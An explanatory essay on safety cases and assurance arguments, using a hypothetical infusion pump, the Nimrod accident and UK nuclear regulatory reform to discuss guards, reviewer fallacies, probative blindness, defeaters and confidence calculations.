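Haddon-Cave wanted simpler documents and rules. Engineers can also simplify what the documents have to explain by adding a guard. A guard is a simple part that checks what a complicated part is about to do and blocks anything outside a safe range, often called the safe envelope. The pump's limiter guards against nurses' mistakes, and it would work equally well against a computer's.

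Suppose the manufacturer offers a version of the pump in which a program chooses the rate. Every minute, it takes 12 readings from the patient, such as pulse and blood pressure, and calculates a rate from patterns it learned from old hospital records. Nobody can say in detail why it chooses one rate over another. Testing cannot show what it would do in every case either. If each reading can take 100 values, there are 100¹², or 10²⁴, possible combinations, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 30 billion years.

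The limiter checks only the dose the program sets. If the limit is 10 milligrams an hour and the program sets the dose at 40, the limiter blocks it, whatever the program based it on. To judge whether the pump could give an overdose, the medical director therefore has to understand the stored limits, the comparison, the motor and the bags, as before. They can leave the program's 12 readings to somebody else.

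This works only if the program cannot interfere with the limiter. If both run on one processor, a crash could stop both. If the program can update the list of drugs, it might raise the limits. Someone has to check that the two are properly separated, and testing the limiter on its own will not show whether they are.

The limiter also protects against only one kind of harm, doses that are too large. It would not stop the program from cutting off a drug that keeps a patient's blood pressure up. The manufacturer could add a minimum rate, but would then have to decide what the pump should do after refusing a command. Stopping is usually safer with a strong painkiller, but it could kill a patient who needs the blood-pressure drug. For that drug, the pump should probably continue at the last permitted rate and sound an alarm. Choosing between these responses requires a doctor's knowledge, even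 if the limiter itself is simple.

Nor does the limiter deal with bags of the wrong strength. A different guard could. Suppose the strongest bag on the market contains 4 milligrams per millilitre. If a mechanical stop prevents the motor from delivering more than 2.5 millilitres an hour, no bag can give the patient more than

2.5 × 4 = 10 milligrams an hour.

The director would no longer need to know how the pharmacy orders its drugs, only that nobody sells a more concentrated bag. But with the ordinary bags, which contain 1 milligram per millilitre, the pump could deliver at most 2.5 milligrams an hour. A patient who needed 8 milligrams an hour would receive less than a third of the dose. A scanner that reads the label on each bag would avoid this problem, but the hospital would then have to rely on the labels being correct.

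A design change could have done something similar for the Nimrod. The MOD team's leader told the inquest that putting fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe was a "fundamental design flaw", Army Technology reported. Haddon-Cave identified three possible sources of fuel but only one source of ignition. If the designers had kept the pipe out of the compartment, an overflow or a leaking coupling would have been far less dangerous, and nobody would have needed to work out which was more likely. Fire suppression in the compartment, whose absence the safety case did not address, would have been a weaker safeguard because it acts only once a fire has started.

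### The dispute over length and pace

The UK is now reforming nuclear regulation, partly because of similar complaints about complexity. A taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton published its final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, in November 2025. It made 47 recommendations and called for a "radical reset", according to World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations*. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the taskforce blamed delays on risk aversion and on overly complex procedures that reduce accountability. The taskforce wanted regulation to be more proportionate to the risks and the safety process to use more digital tools, including AI.

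Fingleton's taskforce praised the industry's safety record and did not claim that the existing system was unsafe. Most of the organisations it consulted spoke of how much people trust the regulators. Nuclear Engineering International quotes the taskforce as saying that there is "no intent to weaken nuclear safety" and that it expects simpler processes to improve safety by directing effort where it matters most. This is a prediction, but the Nimrod case gives the reasoning some support. Haddon-Cave found the MOD's safety organisation so complicated that it was hard to tell who was responsible for what.

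Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) are much more suspicious of the hurry. *Fission for Algorithms*, their report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argues that governments are undermining nuclear regulation to supply power for AI. It appeared earlier in November than Fingleton's final report, and much of its evidence comes from the United States. It cites a forecast that data centres will need 160 per cent more power by 2030, and says that AI companies hope to get 5 to 50 gigawatts from nuclear energy by 2028. AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations*, which adapts part of the report, says that nuclear projects often take ten to twenty years and cannot safely keep pace with AI.

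The demand figures explain why governments want faster licences, but they do not show that faster reviews are worse. The evidence about the regulator's independence is more direct. In *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence*, the AI Now Institute describes presidential orders that require the US nuclear regulator to set shorter licensing timelines and call for it to consult the Departments of Defense and Energy about radiation exposure limits. The institute objects that both departments have an incentive to speed up AI adoption and lack relevant experience with those limits.

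The two sides disagree most clearly about AI tools. Fingleton's taskforce wants the safety process to use more of them. The AI Now Institute, in *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, wants the US government to prohibit generative AI in permitting, because such systems often make mistakes and even a tiny error could compromise a safety threshold.

The UK Chancellor accepted all 47 of Fingleton's recommendations in principle at the 2025 Budget, and the government published a full response in March 2026. The energy minister, Shanks (2026), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, agreed that the current system is "fragmented, slow, and overly cautious" and promised to make it faster while maintaining high safety standards. ONR published its shorter guide to safety cases and its draft principles in summer 2026. The government expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027,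 if Parliament passes the necessary laws in time.

Shanks also promised to strengthen safety "by focusing on outcomes", in the version of his statement published by the UK Parliament (2026). That is a good aim if it means checking the plant as well as the paperwork, but a poor one if it means relying on the absence of accidents, because the Nimrod looked safe for decades by that measure.

The Nimrod safety case took four years and still contained rushed work, so a safety case's length and the time spent on it don't show how carefully anyone thought about the hazards. BAE Systems and the MOD wrote it during a period of constant reform. Human Factors 101 mentions more than 900 cost-cutting initiatives in the MOD's logistics organisation, and a target of saving 20 per cent in five years. In chapter 13 of the Nimrod Review (put online by UKMAMS OBA, an RAF veterans' association), Haddon-Cave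 notes that nobody was monitoring trends in fuel leaks or analysing past failures of the ducts. He concluded that change can seriously damage safety unless the organisation plans it, pays for it and manages it properly.

There is reason to be cautious about the 2027 deadline, because inspectors and site staff will have to learn new rules while doing their ordinary work. Safety cases can still be shortened, but whoever shortens the pump's might cut the assumption about the bags because it has no supporting evidence, and the next person to order drugs would then have no warning.

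## What reviewers notice and miss when they read an argument

QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading BAE Systems' reports, so we can learn little from QinetiQ's failure about what a conscientious reviewer would have found. Even a reviewer who reads everything has to rely on a document written by someone who usually knows the system better.

### A review, stage by stage

Tim Kelly, the York researcher who warned about diagrams, developed a staged method for reviewing an argument. A version of it appears in the *GSN Community Standard* (2021), from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network. The reviewer works out what the argument is, checks its structure, checks whether it is explained fully enough to follow, and then tries to defeat it. The reviewer also audits the evidence. The later stages take more effort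 and more knowledge of the field. The group advises reviewers to stop if an argument fails a stage, because an argument that seems weak may only be badly expressed.

Reviewers complain that they often need "industrial archaeology" to work out what the argument is. They can then spend several rounds of comments on presentation before anyone discusses safety.

For the infusion pump, the reviewer would start with the scope of the top claim, which is that the limiter stops every command that would give a patient on the adult wards too high an hourly dose. The case does not cover an overdose that happens without a command, such as when a nurse opens the pump's door and the drug runs freely out of the bag. A director who remembers the claim as "this pump can't give an overdose" therefore believes more than the author argued. The reviewer should also ask whether the pumps will stay on the adult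 wards, since hospitals lend equipment. An author can make almost any claim easy to support by narrowing its context, and the working group's example is a system that is "safe on Tuesdays".

Next, the reviewer traces each line of the argument down to its evidence, looking for unsupported claims, evidence with no clear purpose, and circular reasoning. In the pump's case, this takes a minute and shows that the assumption about the bags has no evidence. Software can do some of these checks because they concern only the structure of the argument.

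Questioning an inference is harder. The reviewer looks for circumstances in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. In the working group's example, the premise is that a vehicle is travelling at 80 miles per hour, and the conclusion is that the driver is breaking the speed limit. If the vehicle is on a private road, the premise is still true but the conclusion no longer follows. The group calls this undercutting. In a rebuttal, the reviewer has evidence for the opposite conclusion.

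A report from another hospital that the limiter had accepted a command above the limit would rebut the pump's second sub-claim. If the reviewer instead learned that the engineers had entered all 5,000 test commands before starting the pump, that would undercut the sub-claim, because the tests would not have covered a nurse raising the rate during an infusion. A determined reviewer can undercut any inductive step, so the group asks reviewers to use judgement about which doubts to pursue.

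Reviewers should also ask whether separate pieces of evidence are independent. The pharmacist compared the pump's stored limits with the hospital's prescribing guide. If the engineers used the same guide to decide which test commands were above the limit, a misprint in it would get past both checks, and the test record would add much less to the pharmacist's signature than it seems to. The group recommends naming the specific weakness, because an author can do more with "lack of coverage" than with "insufficient argument".

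The reviewer then has to read the evidence. In the pump's case, engineers measured the flow after 200 refusals and never found the refused rate. Suppose the limit is 10 milligrams an hour, the limiter refused a command for 40, and on three occasions the motor ran at 25. The author's summary would be accurate, because the motor never ran at 40, but a patient would still have received two and a half times the limit. Only someone who read the full record would know. The reviewer should also ask who produced the record and how many mistakes it contains, since visible mistakes are a reason to distrust the rest.

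The last task is to look for what is missing. The table had an empty space for the bags but none for the open door. The working group says that a reviewer needs extensive knowledge of the field to notice such omissions. A nurse might ask about the door immediately, while a logician could read the case ten times without thinking of it. The group also recommends review inside the organisation, because the people who know a system best are often the hardest to convince that it is safe. The hospital could ask the technician who services the pumps what they find unconvincing.

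### Two reviewers and three real cases

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) reports what two reviewers found in real safety cases. The team's earlier studies of failed systems had led them to suspect that faulty reasoning was common. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that people outside the field could follow. Two members of the team read each case separately, marked any reasoning they thought was faulty, and wrote down why. The two then met to agree on which comments identified real fallacies.

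The first case supported a plan by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, to let aircraft fly with less vertical distance between them. The second concerned a store for radioactive waste in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland. The third was a preliminary study of a single safety case for all the airspace of EUROCONTROL's member states.

| Safety case | What the reviewers read | Found by A | Found by B | Different fallacies | Found by both |
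|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | Nine pages of diagrams | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Opalinus Clay | 22 pages of bulleted prose | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Whole airspace | Two pages of diagrams | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

(The last column comes from subtracting the number of different fallacies from the two reviewers' combined count. The table leaves out a third comment by A on the Opalinus Clay case, which the reviewers later agreed was mistaken.)

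The two reviewers found 45 fallacies in total, but only eight were found by both. They differed partly because the vertical separation case used one weak inference repeatedly, and reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few times while reviewer B marked every instance. Excluding that type of fallacy in that case, A found 22, B found 11, and both found 4.

These figures allow a rough guess at how many fallacies neither reviewer found. A found 4 of B's 11. If A found the same share of all the fallacies, the total would be about

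22 × 11 ÷ 4 ≈ 60.

The reviewers found 29 of these between them, so they would have missed about half. This guess assumes that all the fallacies were equally easy to find, and it is shaky because it depends on only four fallacies that both reviewers found. The reviewers may also have disagreed about what counts as a fallacy. In the vertical separation case, each marked two passages as ambiguous or misleading, and they chose different passages. Even so, a decision maker who relied on either reviewer alone would not have heard about many of the problems the other found.

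Reviewers can easily miss the repeated weak inference because the evidence looks relevant. For example, one claim in the vertical separation case was that there was enough evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. In three of the four supporting statements, the only assertion was that someone had specified various parts of the training, but a fully specified course can still teach the wrong things.

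Both reviewers noticed that the whole-airspace study left out the handover of aircraft between controllers in neighbouring regions. The study concluded that the whole was safe because its parts were, a mistake that Greenwell and colleagues call fallacious composition. A hospital would make the same mistake if it argued that a ward was safe because each pump on it was. Two pumps could each give a patient 8 milligrams an hour of the same drug, within a limit of 10, but the patient would receive 16.

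The team combined its findings with five general lists of fallacies to produce a list of 33 for safety engineers with no training in logic. One is arguing from ignorance, such as concluding that there are no other hazards because nobody has evidence of any. This is acceptable only after a thorough search. The team left out deliberate deception, assuming that safety arguments do not contain it, but the Nimrod handover meetings suggest that this assumption is too generous.

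This study is good evidence that real safety cases can contain bad reasoning and that two careful readers can find different faults. It can't show how common either problem is, because there were only three cases and two were preliminary. The reviewers also belonged to the team that expected to find fallacies. They judged the form of each argument, not whether the airspace or the waste store was safe. They didn't need to understand air traffic control to find a fallacy, because the team had picked cases that outsiders could analyse.

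Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials to test whether their list helps reviewers, but had no results to report in 2006. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues wrote in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2016) that people still reviewed safety arguments by hand, which required expensive expertise.

### Whether assurance cases work

*Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2017), a year-long study for NASA, examines whether assurance cases do any good. It draws on a survey of more than 50 sources and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. For each of seven claimed benefits, it gives the supposed mechanism, the evidence for and against, and the caveats. The study is useful for finding out what engineers believe and why, but interviews and a literature survey cannot measure whether reviewers catch more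 dangerous faults when they have an assurance case.

It is also unsettled whether diagrams help. In its *Assurance Case Guidance* (SCSC-159, 2021), the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group prefers diagrams to a case written entirely in prose. The group says that many people cannot write clearly, that readers may need several attempts to understand a passage, that cross-references interrupt the argument, and that prose makes it hard for people to reach a shared understanding. These reasons are plausible, but the group gives no figures comparing how well people understand the two forms.

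In the fallacy study, reviewers found 2 fallacies in 22 pages of prose and 43 in 11 pages of diagrams. Different organisations wrote these cases on different subjects, so the counts are weak evidence that prose is better. The diagrams may have contained more mistakes, or may have made mistakes easier to see. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to write one argument in both forms and assign readers to them at random.

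Neither Greenwell's team nor Rinehart's tested whether reviewers understood the system itself, so their work does not show how much an assurance case helps a reviewer understand it. A study of that question would need to test readers' understanding of the system as well as their memory of the argument.

### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to the purpose of a safety case. Like Haddon-Cave, she worries that people who set out to show that a system is safe will mostly find support for that view. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out, believe and remember whatever fits one's existing opinion. Leveson wants the certification of a system to focus on "attempting to show that it is unsafe", as quoted by the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group.

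People also tend to examine unwelcome evidence more strictly than welcome evidence. Suppose another hospital reports an overdose from the same pump. The manufacturer might spend weeks asking whether the nurse misread the screen. If the hospital had reported a year without problems, the manufacturer would probably have filed the report without asking how carefully anyone had looked for problems.

The working group concedes most of this. It points out that official definitions encourage the bias. For example, the UK's Military Aviation Authority asks for a "compelling" case that an air system is safe. The group prefers the definition ONR used at the time, which required a description of the hazards and the measures against them. It proposes that a case cover both the safe and unsafe characteristics of a system. Alternatively, one team could write a safety case and another an "unsafe case",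 as a court hears both the prosecution and the defence.

The group does not accept Leveson's whole proposal, because a document that aims only to show danger could be biased in the other direction. It also argues that a safety case can succeed without establishing its top claim. If the pump's case shows that nobody knows how strong the bags are, the director learns something important from it. This may be the group's best answer, because a team that sees its task this way has less reason to call an unresolved hazard tolerable just to finish the document.

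Rushby accepts that confirmation bias is the main human weakness to guard against when people evaluate a case, but he separates it from the doubts that a case openly acknowledges. If whoever wrote the pump's case admits that 5,000 tests leave some uncertainty, a reviewer can consider how much it matters to the top claim. This only works for doubts that somebody has written down, and bias makes people less likely to do that. In later work, Rushby and Bloomfield try to correct this by making the search for defeaters part of building the case.

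Only part of the criticism has evidence behind it. Psychologists have documented confirmation bias in many settings, and there is some support for the idea that safety cases are one-sided. Greenwell and colleagues left fallacies about refutation off their list because authors seldom include refutations in safety cases. But nobody in this exchange offers a comparison showing that assurance cases make reviewers more biased than other methods do. An inspector working through the 71 objectives in DO-178C may also expect to find that the developer has met them.

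There is even less evidence for the remedies. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group admits that its sources mostly offer no reliable way to remove bias. It cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that the best people can do is recognise situations where mistakes are likely and try harder when the stakes are high. The group also suggests asking colleagues "Why am I wrong?" instead of "Am I right?", because the second question mostly attracts answers from people who agree. This takes so little effort that a hospital could reasonably try it without waiting for an experiment.

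### Checks that could not have changed anyone's mind

An unbiased reviewer can still give too much weight to a check that reveals little. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use "probative blindness" for a safety activity that gives people confidence out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. They say regulators typically assume that an activity that shows a system to be safe would also have revealed a danger if there had been one. An activity is probatively blind when this assumption is false.

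Rae and Alexander call a specific activity at a particular time probatively blind if somebody intends or believes that it provides new information about safety, but the organisation's beliefs don't change as a result. A poster telling nurses to check their bags is not probatively blind, because nobody thinks it provides information. Neither is a test that nobody carried out. Rae and Alexander are mainly concerned with the beliefs of the people who make decisions, who may not be the people who do the checking.

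The third part of the definition needs care because a good check can leave beliefs unchanged. If a pharmacist inspects the bags properly and finds nothing wrong, the director's beliefs may not change. The check was still good if a bad result could have occurred and someone would have acted on it. A reviewer can therefore ask three questions about any activity in a safety case. What result would have counted against the claim? If the danger were real, would the activity have produced that result? What would the organisation have done about it?

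Suppose the hospital tries to fill the gap in the pump's case by having the pharmacy manager sign a statement that the bags are at the expected concentration. The manager copies the concentration from an old order form.

| Activity | Result that would count against the claim | Would a real fault produce it? | What would happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist's check | A stored limit is higher than the one in the guide | Yes, unless the guide is wrong too | The technician corrects the limit |
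| 5,000 test commands | The limiter accepts a command above the limit | Only if the fault affects the kinds of command that the engineers tried | The manufacturer repairs the software |
| Bench test of the motor | The pump delivers more than the limit after a refusal | Only if the engineers recorded every excessive rate, and not just the refused one | The hospital delays approval |
| Manager's statement | None | No, because the manager never looks at a bag | Nothing |

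The manager's statement fails the test, and a little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a tenth of the bags are double strength, and otherwise all of them are correct. The manager would sign in either case, so after the signature the chance of a problem is still 20 per cent. If a pharmacist instead reads the labels on 20 bags chosen at random from a large stock, and the labels are accurate, the chance of missing the problem is

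0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

If all 20 labels are correct, the chance that there is a problem falls to

(0.2 × 0.12) ÷ (0.2 × 0.12 + 0.8) ≈ 0.03,

or about 3 per cent. Both activities produce a signed sheet of paper, and in a diagram of the case they would look the same.

Probative blindness is a property of a particular activity, not of the technique it uses. A manager's signature on a check of infusion bags is worth something if the manager has read the labels. A good inspection is worth little if the pharmacist finds a double-strength bag but nobody who can stop the pumps is told.

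An organization can also do a great deal of safety work and learn very little from it. Rae and Alexander mention the Challenger space shuttle, which exploded in 1986. Before the accident, NASA was willing to spend heavily on managing safety but very reluctant to believe it had real safety problems.

They looked for probative blindness in four major accidents, using official reports and other documents. They chose accidents in which beliefs about safety had played a significant part, so their work does not show how often blind activities occur in ordinary organisations. They also had to assume that people acted reasonably on what they believed, because actions alone do not show whether someone made an honest mistake or was negligent. The idea fits QinetiQ's part in the Nimrod case well enough, since nothing in the reports it never read could have affected its decision to sign.

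The three questions work best before anyone knows the results, because afterwards almost everyone will say that they would have acted on bad news. Rae and Alexander trust what people did before an accident more than what they say about it later. A reviewer can likewise ask what happened the last time a check failed. If the pharmacy found a wrong bag last year and the hospital stopped the pumps that day, the director has good reason to take the next clean result seriously. A check that has never failed is harder to judge, because the bags may always have been right or the check may be unable to detect a wrong one. Planting a wrong bag would help show whether the check can detect one.

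The director can also apply the test to the review by asking the assessor what finding would have led them to recommend refusal and where they looked for it. An assessor who opened the bench records can answer that any flow above the limit would have been enough and name the pages they checked. Even if their report sounds confident, an assessor who read only the summary could not have found such a flow.

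## Counter-arguments, residual doubt and confidence figures

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. An assessor who can say what finding would have made them recommend refusal has named one. In their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby propose that authors record these doubts, and how they responded to them, in the case itself. People who use the method judge the argument in favour of the system, then the doubts against it, and then any remaining doubt. They may also express their confidence as a number, which is the most disputed part of the method.

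### How Assurance 2.0 judges a case

The positive argument has to be valid and sound. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) limits arguments to five simple kinds of step, so software can check validity from the diagram alone. Validity requires that the parts connect, that there is one top claim, and that every line of argument ends in evidence, an assumption or a doubt that somebody has accepted. Soundness also requires the premises to be true, which people have to judge by reading the written justification for each step.

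Bloomfield and Rushby want an assurance case's justification to be indefeasible, meaning that people have considered the credible objections thoroughly enough to be confident that none remains that could change the decision. They also want each step to be deductive, so that the claim must be true if everything below it is. In 2015, Rushby expected every case to contain some inductive steps. By the time of *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) thought that every such step "harbors an anonymous doubt", which the case's author should remove if possible and otherwise name.

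In the infusion pump's assurance case, one step generalises from 5,000 test commands to every command a nurse could enter. To make that step deductive, the author has to add a side-claim, such as "the test commands cover every way the limiter could fail". Nobody can be sure this is true, but once the author has written it down, the director can ask the engineers about it.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish the test result, "something measured", from the conclusion drawn from it, "something useful". A well-known wartime example shows why. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its aircraft, and counted the bullet holes in those that had returned from combat. It found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes, rather than on the fuselage, because the count covered only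 aircraft that had survived, and those with heavy damage to the engines had mostly not come back.

The director learns from the positive argument why the pump should be safe and what has to be true for that to hold. They do not learn how hard anyone searched for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. A reviewer can attach a doubt, even one as vague as "I think there is something wrong here", to any part of the diagram. The affected claim then counts as unsupported until somebody investigates. If the investigator refutes the doubt, the claim counts as supported again, and the record stays in the case for later readers with the same doubt. If the investigator confirms it, the author has to change the argument or the system, unless the flaw is small enough to accept.

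Confirming a doubt usually removes the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. If an investigator confirms that nobody at the hospital checks the strength of the bags, every bag may still be the correct strength, but the hospital no longer has a reason to think so.

Some doubts survive because nobody can settle them, or because settling them would cost too much. The decision maker has to accept or refuse these residual doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby grade them by how likely the team is to be wrong in setting the doubt aside, and by the worst that could follow:

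| Grade | Meaning | May it remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | A single doubt poses too much risk | No, the author must remove it or reduce the risk |
| Minor | Tolerable alone, but many could add up to too much risk | Only if the whole group is manageable |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts whose number and combined severity are tolerable | Yes |
| Negligible | Trivial even in large numbers | Yes |

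The doubt about the bags comes from outside the pump. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds the category "contextual doubt" for this and mentions monitoring during use as one way to manage it. The director might accept the doubt on condition that the pharmacy reports every change of supplier.

The director learns most about their own decision from this last stage, because it sets out the doubts they are agreeing to accept. The result also depends heavily on who does the grading. The Ministry of Defence team graded the Nimrod's fire hazard "Tolerable", and a team with the same habits could grade a serious doubt "negligible" just as easily. Bloomfield and Rushby require a justification for each grade, which an assessor can at least question.

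### Building a case out of doubts

In eliminative argumentation, an author collects reasons to disbelieve a claim and tries to remove them one at a time, rather than collecting reasons to believe it as most authors do. To argue that a pump is safe, for example, the author tries to refute the claim that it is unsafe. Charles Weinstock, John Goodenough and Ari Klein developed the method from Francis Bacon's 1620 idea that a scientist can establish a theory by refuting every reason why it might be false.

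*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes defeaters by what they attack. Rebutting and undercutting defeaters attack claims and inferences, as in the reviews described earlier, and undermining defeaters attack the evidence. An eliminative argument for the pump might include these:

| Doubt | What it attacks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
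| The stored limit is wrong for some drug | A claim | The pharmacist's signed check |
| The pharmacist used an old edition of the prescribing guide | The evidence | The edition number on the signed check |
| The engineers tried only wildly excessive commands | The step from the tests to the claim | The test record, which lists many commands just above each limit |
| The bags are stronger than the software expects | The assumption | None |

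The second doubt is about the answer to the first. The author keeps questioning each answer until reaching evidence that nobody has reason to doubt, or a step that is true by definition.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that Goodenough and his colleagues proposed for such arguments. It is written x|y, where y is the number of defeaters and x is the number the author has resolved. The pump scores 3|4. Confidence is supposed to rise with each doubt removed, but the score does not define by how much, and here the only unresolved doubt is the one that could mean a patient gets 16 milligrams instead of 10. An author could raise the score to 93|94 by listing 90 trivial doubts and answering them all. If a nurse then pointed out that the drug can run freely when somebody opens the pump's door, the score would get worse even though the hospital now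 understood the pump better.

Bloomfield and Rushby cite a 2023 paper by Millet and colleagues as a successful application of eliminative argumentation to a large system. The paper covers the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which has to get rid of the particle beams before they damage the accelerator. The method suits a system like this because engineers can express most doubts as the same kind of failure, in which a fault happens and the beam stays on. The example is evidence that the method is practical for a complicated machine, but much weaker evidence that it helps people understand the machine better. Showing that would require a comparison with readers of an ordinary assurance case.

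### What a passed test is worth

Counting resolved doubts treats every answer as equally good. Confirmation measures are a way to say how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. Let C be the claim that the limiter refuses every command above the limit, and E the evidence that it passed its test. P(E|C) is the probability that a working limiter would pass, and P(E|not C) the probability that a faulty one would pass anyway. A measure that the mathematician I. J. Good took from wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing compares the two:

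Good's measure = log₁₀ [P(E|C) ÷ P(E|not C)]

A result of 0 means that the evidence is irrelevant, and a negative result means that it counts against the claim. The mathematician John Kemeny and the philosopher Paul Oppenheim proposed another measure, which always lies between −1 and 1:

Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure = [P(E|C) − P(E|not C)] ÷ [P(E|C) + P(E|not C)]

Suppose a working limiter would pass with probability 0.99, allowing for the odd fault in the test equipment. How often a faulty limiter would pass depends on which commands the engineers tried. (These probabilities are invented.)

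| Commands in the test | Chance that a faulty limiter passes | Ratio | Good | Kemeny and Oppenheim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many just above each limit | 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| All ten times over the limit | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

A director who initially gave the limiter a 50 per cent chance of being faulty should be about 77 per cent confident in it after the first test, but only about 52 per cent confident after the second. The engineers could truthfully report either result as "5,000 commands, no failures".

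The engineers can estimate P(E|C) without thinking much about the pump, but to estimate P(E|not C) they have to imagine how the limiter might be broken. It might round 10.4 down to 10, or confuse milligrams with micrograms for one drug, and they have to ask whether the test would have caught each fault. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a scale of words from "certain" to "very surprised", so an assessor could ask how surprised the engineers would be if a faulty limiter passed, rather than ask for a decimal.

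Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, work through a similar example with a model of software testing. In the model, correct software passes with probability 98.53 per cent and incorrect software with probability 33.07 per cent, which gives 0.47 on Good's measure. They trace part of the problem to the test oracle, the reference testers use to determine the right answer. When they require a specification that is easy to test, which makes a good oracle more likely, the probability that incorrect software passes falls to 13.33 per cent and Good's measure rises to 0.87. They admit that the probabilities were "plucked from the air", but they learned from the exercise how much the oracle mattered. The pump's oracle is the prescribing guide, because the engineers used it to decide which commands the limiter should refuse.

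The same reasoning helps people choose what evidence to collect next. If the limiter has passed tests on 5,000 commands, testing 5,000 more of the same sort adds little, because people already expect it to pass. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for evidence that would still be surprising if the claim were false. For the pump, that might be an analysis of the limiter's code by somebody who has not seen the test results.

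### Adding up the doubts

A case depends on several of these judgements at once. Suppose the assessor is 95 per cent confident in each of the pump's three sub-claims, and all three have to be true. The doubt about each is 5 per cent. In the worst case the doubts never overlap, so that each covers different circumstances, and the assessor can be sure only that joint confidence is at least

1 − (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.85.

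If a claim requires three sub-claims, each held with 95 per cent confidence, confidence that all three are true should be at least 85 per cent, whether or not the sub-claims are independent. If they are independent, it is 0.95³, or about 86 per cent. If they can only be false together, it is 95 per cent. Each further required sub-claim at 95 per cent lowers the minimum by five percentage points, so with 20 sub-claims it is zero.

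The total also doesn't show which doubts matter most. Confidence of 99, 99 and 87 per cent in the three sub-claims gives the same 85 per cent as before, but now nearly all the doubt concerns one sub-claim. If that is the one about the motor, another bench test might remove most of the doubt. The total also doesn't reflect what would happen if a doubt turned out to be justified. A 5 per cent doubt about a fault that lets through 10.1 milligrams lowers the total as much as a 5 per cent doubt about one that lets through 40 milligrams.

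If the assessor is 80 per cent confident in the assumption about the bags, the guaranteed total falls to 65 per cent. If the author deletes that assumption from the case, the total goes back up to 85 per cent, but the patients are no safer. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that removing any branch of an argument raises the figure. They reply that the remaining steps would no longer be deductive, so the author would have to repair them. They are right, but only a reviewer who knows that the dose depends on the concentration will notice the gap.

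In August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending this calculation for general use. Their newer method takes account of why an argument has several sub-claims. They apply various formulas to the same three confidences, 90, 85 and 80 per cent:

| How the sub-claims support the claim | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All are required, and nobody knows how the doubts overlap | Subtract all the doubts from 1 | 55% |
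| All are required, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each covers a separate and equal share of the risk | Take the average | 85% |
| Each is an independent way of ruling out the same problems | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 1 | 99.7% |

Three identical judgements can therefore produce an overall confidence anywhere from 55 to 99.7 per cent, depending on the formula. The pump's sub-claims must all hold, because a wrong limit, a failure to refuse an excessive dose or a motor that did not follow commands could each cause an overdose. An analyst who mistook the sub-claims for three independent safeguards would use the last formula and report near certainty. Choosing the right formula takes some understanding of how the pump works, and the director cannot tell from the final percentage whether the analyst had it.

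### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA published a study in 2017 of 12 proposed techniques for calculating confidence in an assurance case. Most used either Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another, or theories for combining evidence that allow for "don't know". They altered the inventors' own examples and repeated the calculations. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Graydon and Holloway found that all 12 techniques could give implausible results.

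In one example, a system's safety depended on engineers having found and eliminated every hazard. With 85 per cent confidence that the list of hazards was complete, the technique gave 89.46 per cent confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the list to 0.01 per cent, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4 per cent, even though the list was now almost certainly incomplete.

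Other examples depend on averaging. Two sub-claims with confidence of 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5 per cent. If an author splits the stronger one into ten smaller claims, each at 95 per cent, the average rises to 90.9 per cent, even though there is no new evidence about the weaker one. When 19 of 20 sub-claims are strong and one is very weak, most of the techniques still give high overall confidence. In the pump's case, 19 careful checks of the motor, screen and casing could outweigh the doubt about the bags.

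Graydon and Holloway concluded that such figures can convey a false sense of precision. Bloomfield and Rushby are not neutral, because they have proposed similar techniques, but they give a serious answer in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. They calculate confidence only after people have judged the argument sound and dealt with its defeaters. Nobody would accept a list of hazards in which they had 0.01 per cent confidence, so the calculation would never begin. If it did, their method would give 0.009 per cent confidence in safety, a sensible result. They call the split into ten claims contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign deserves less confidence than the whole.

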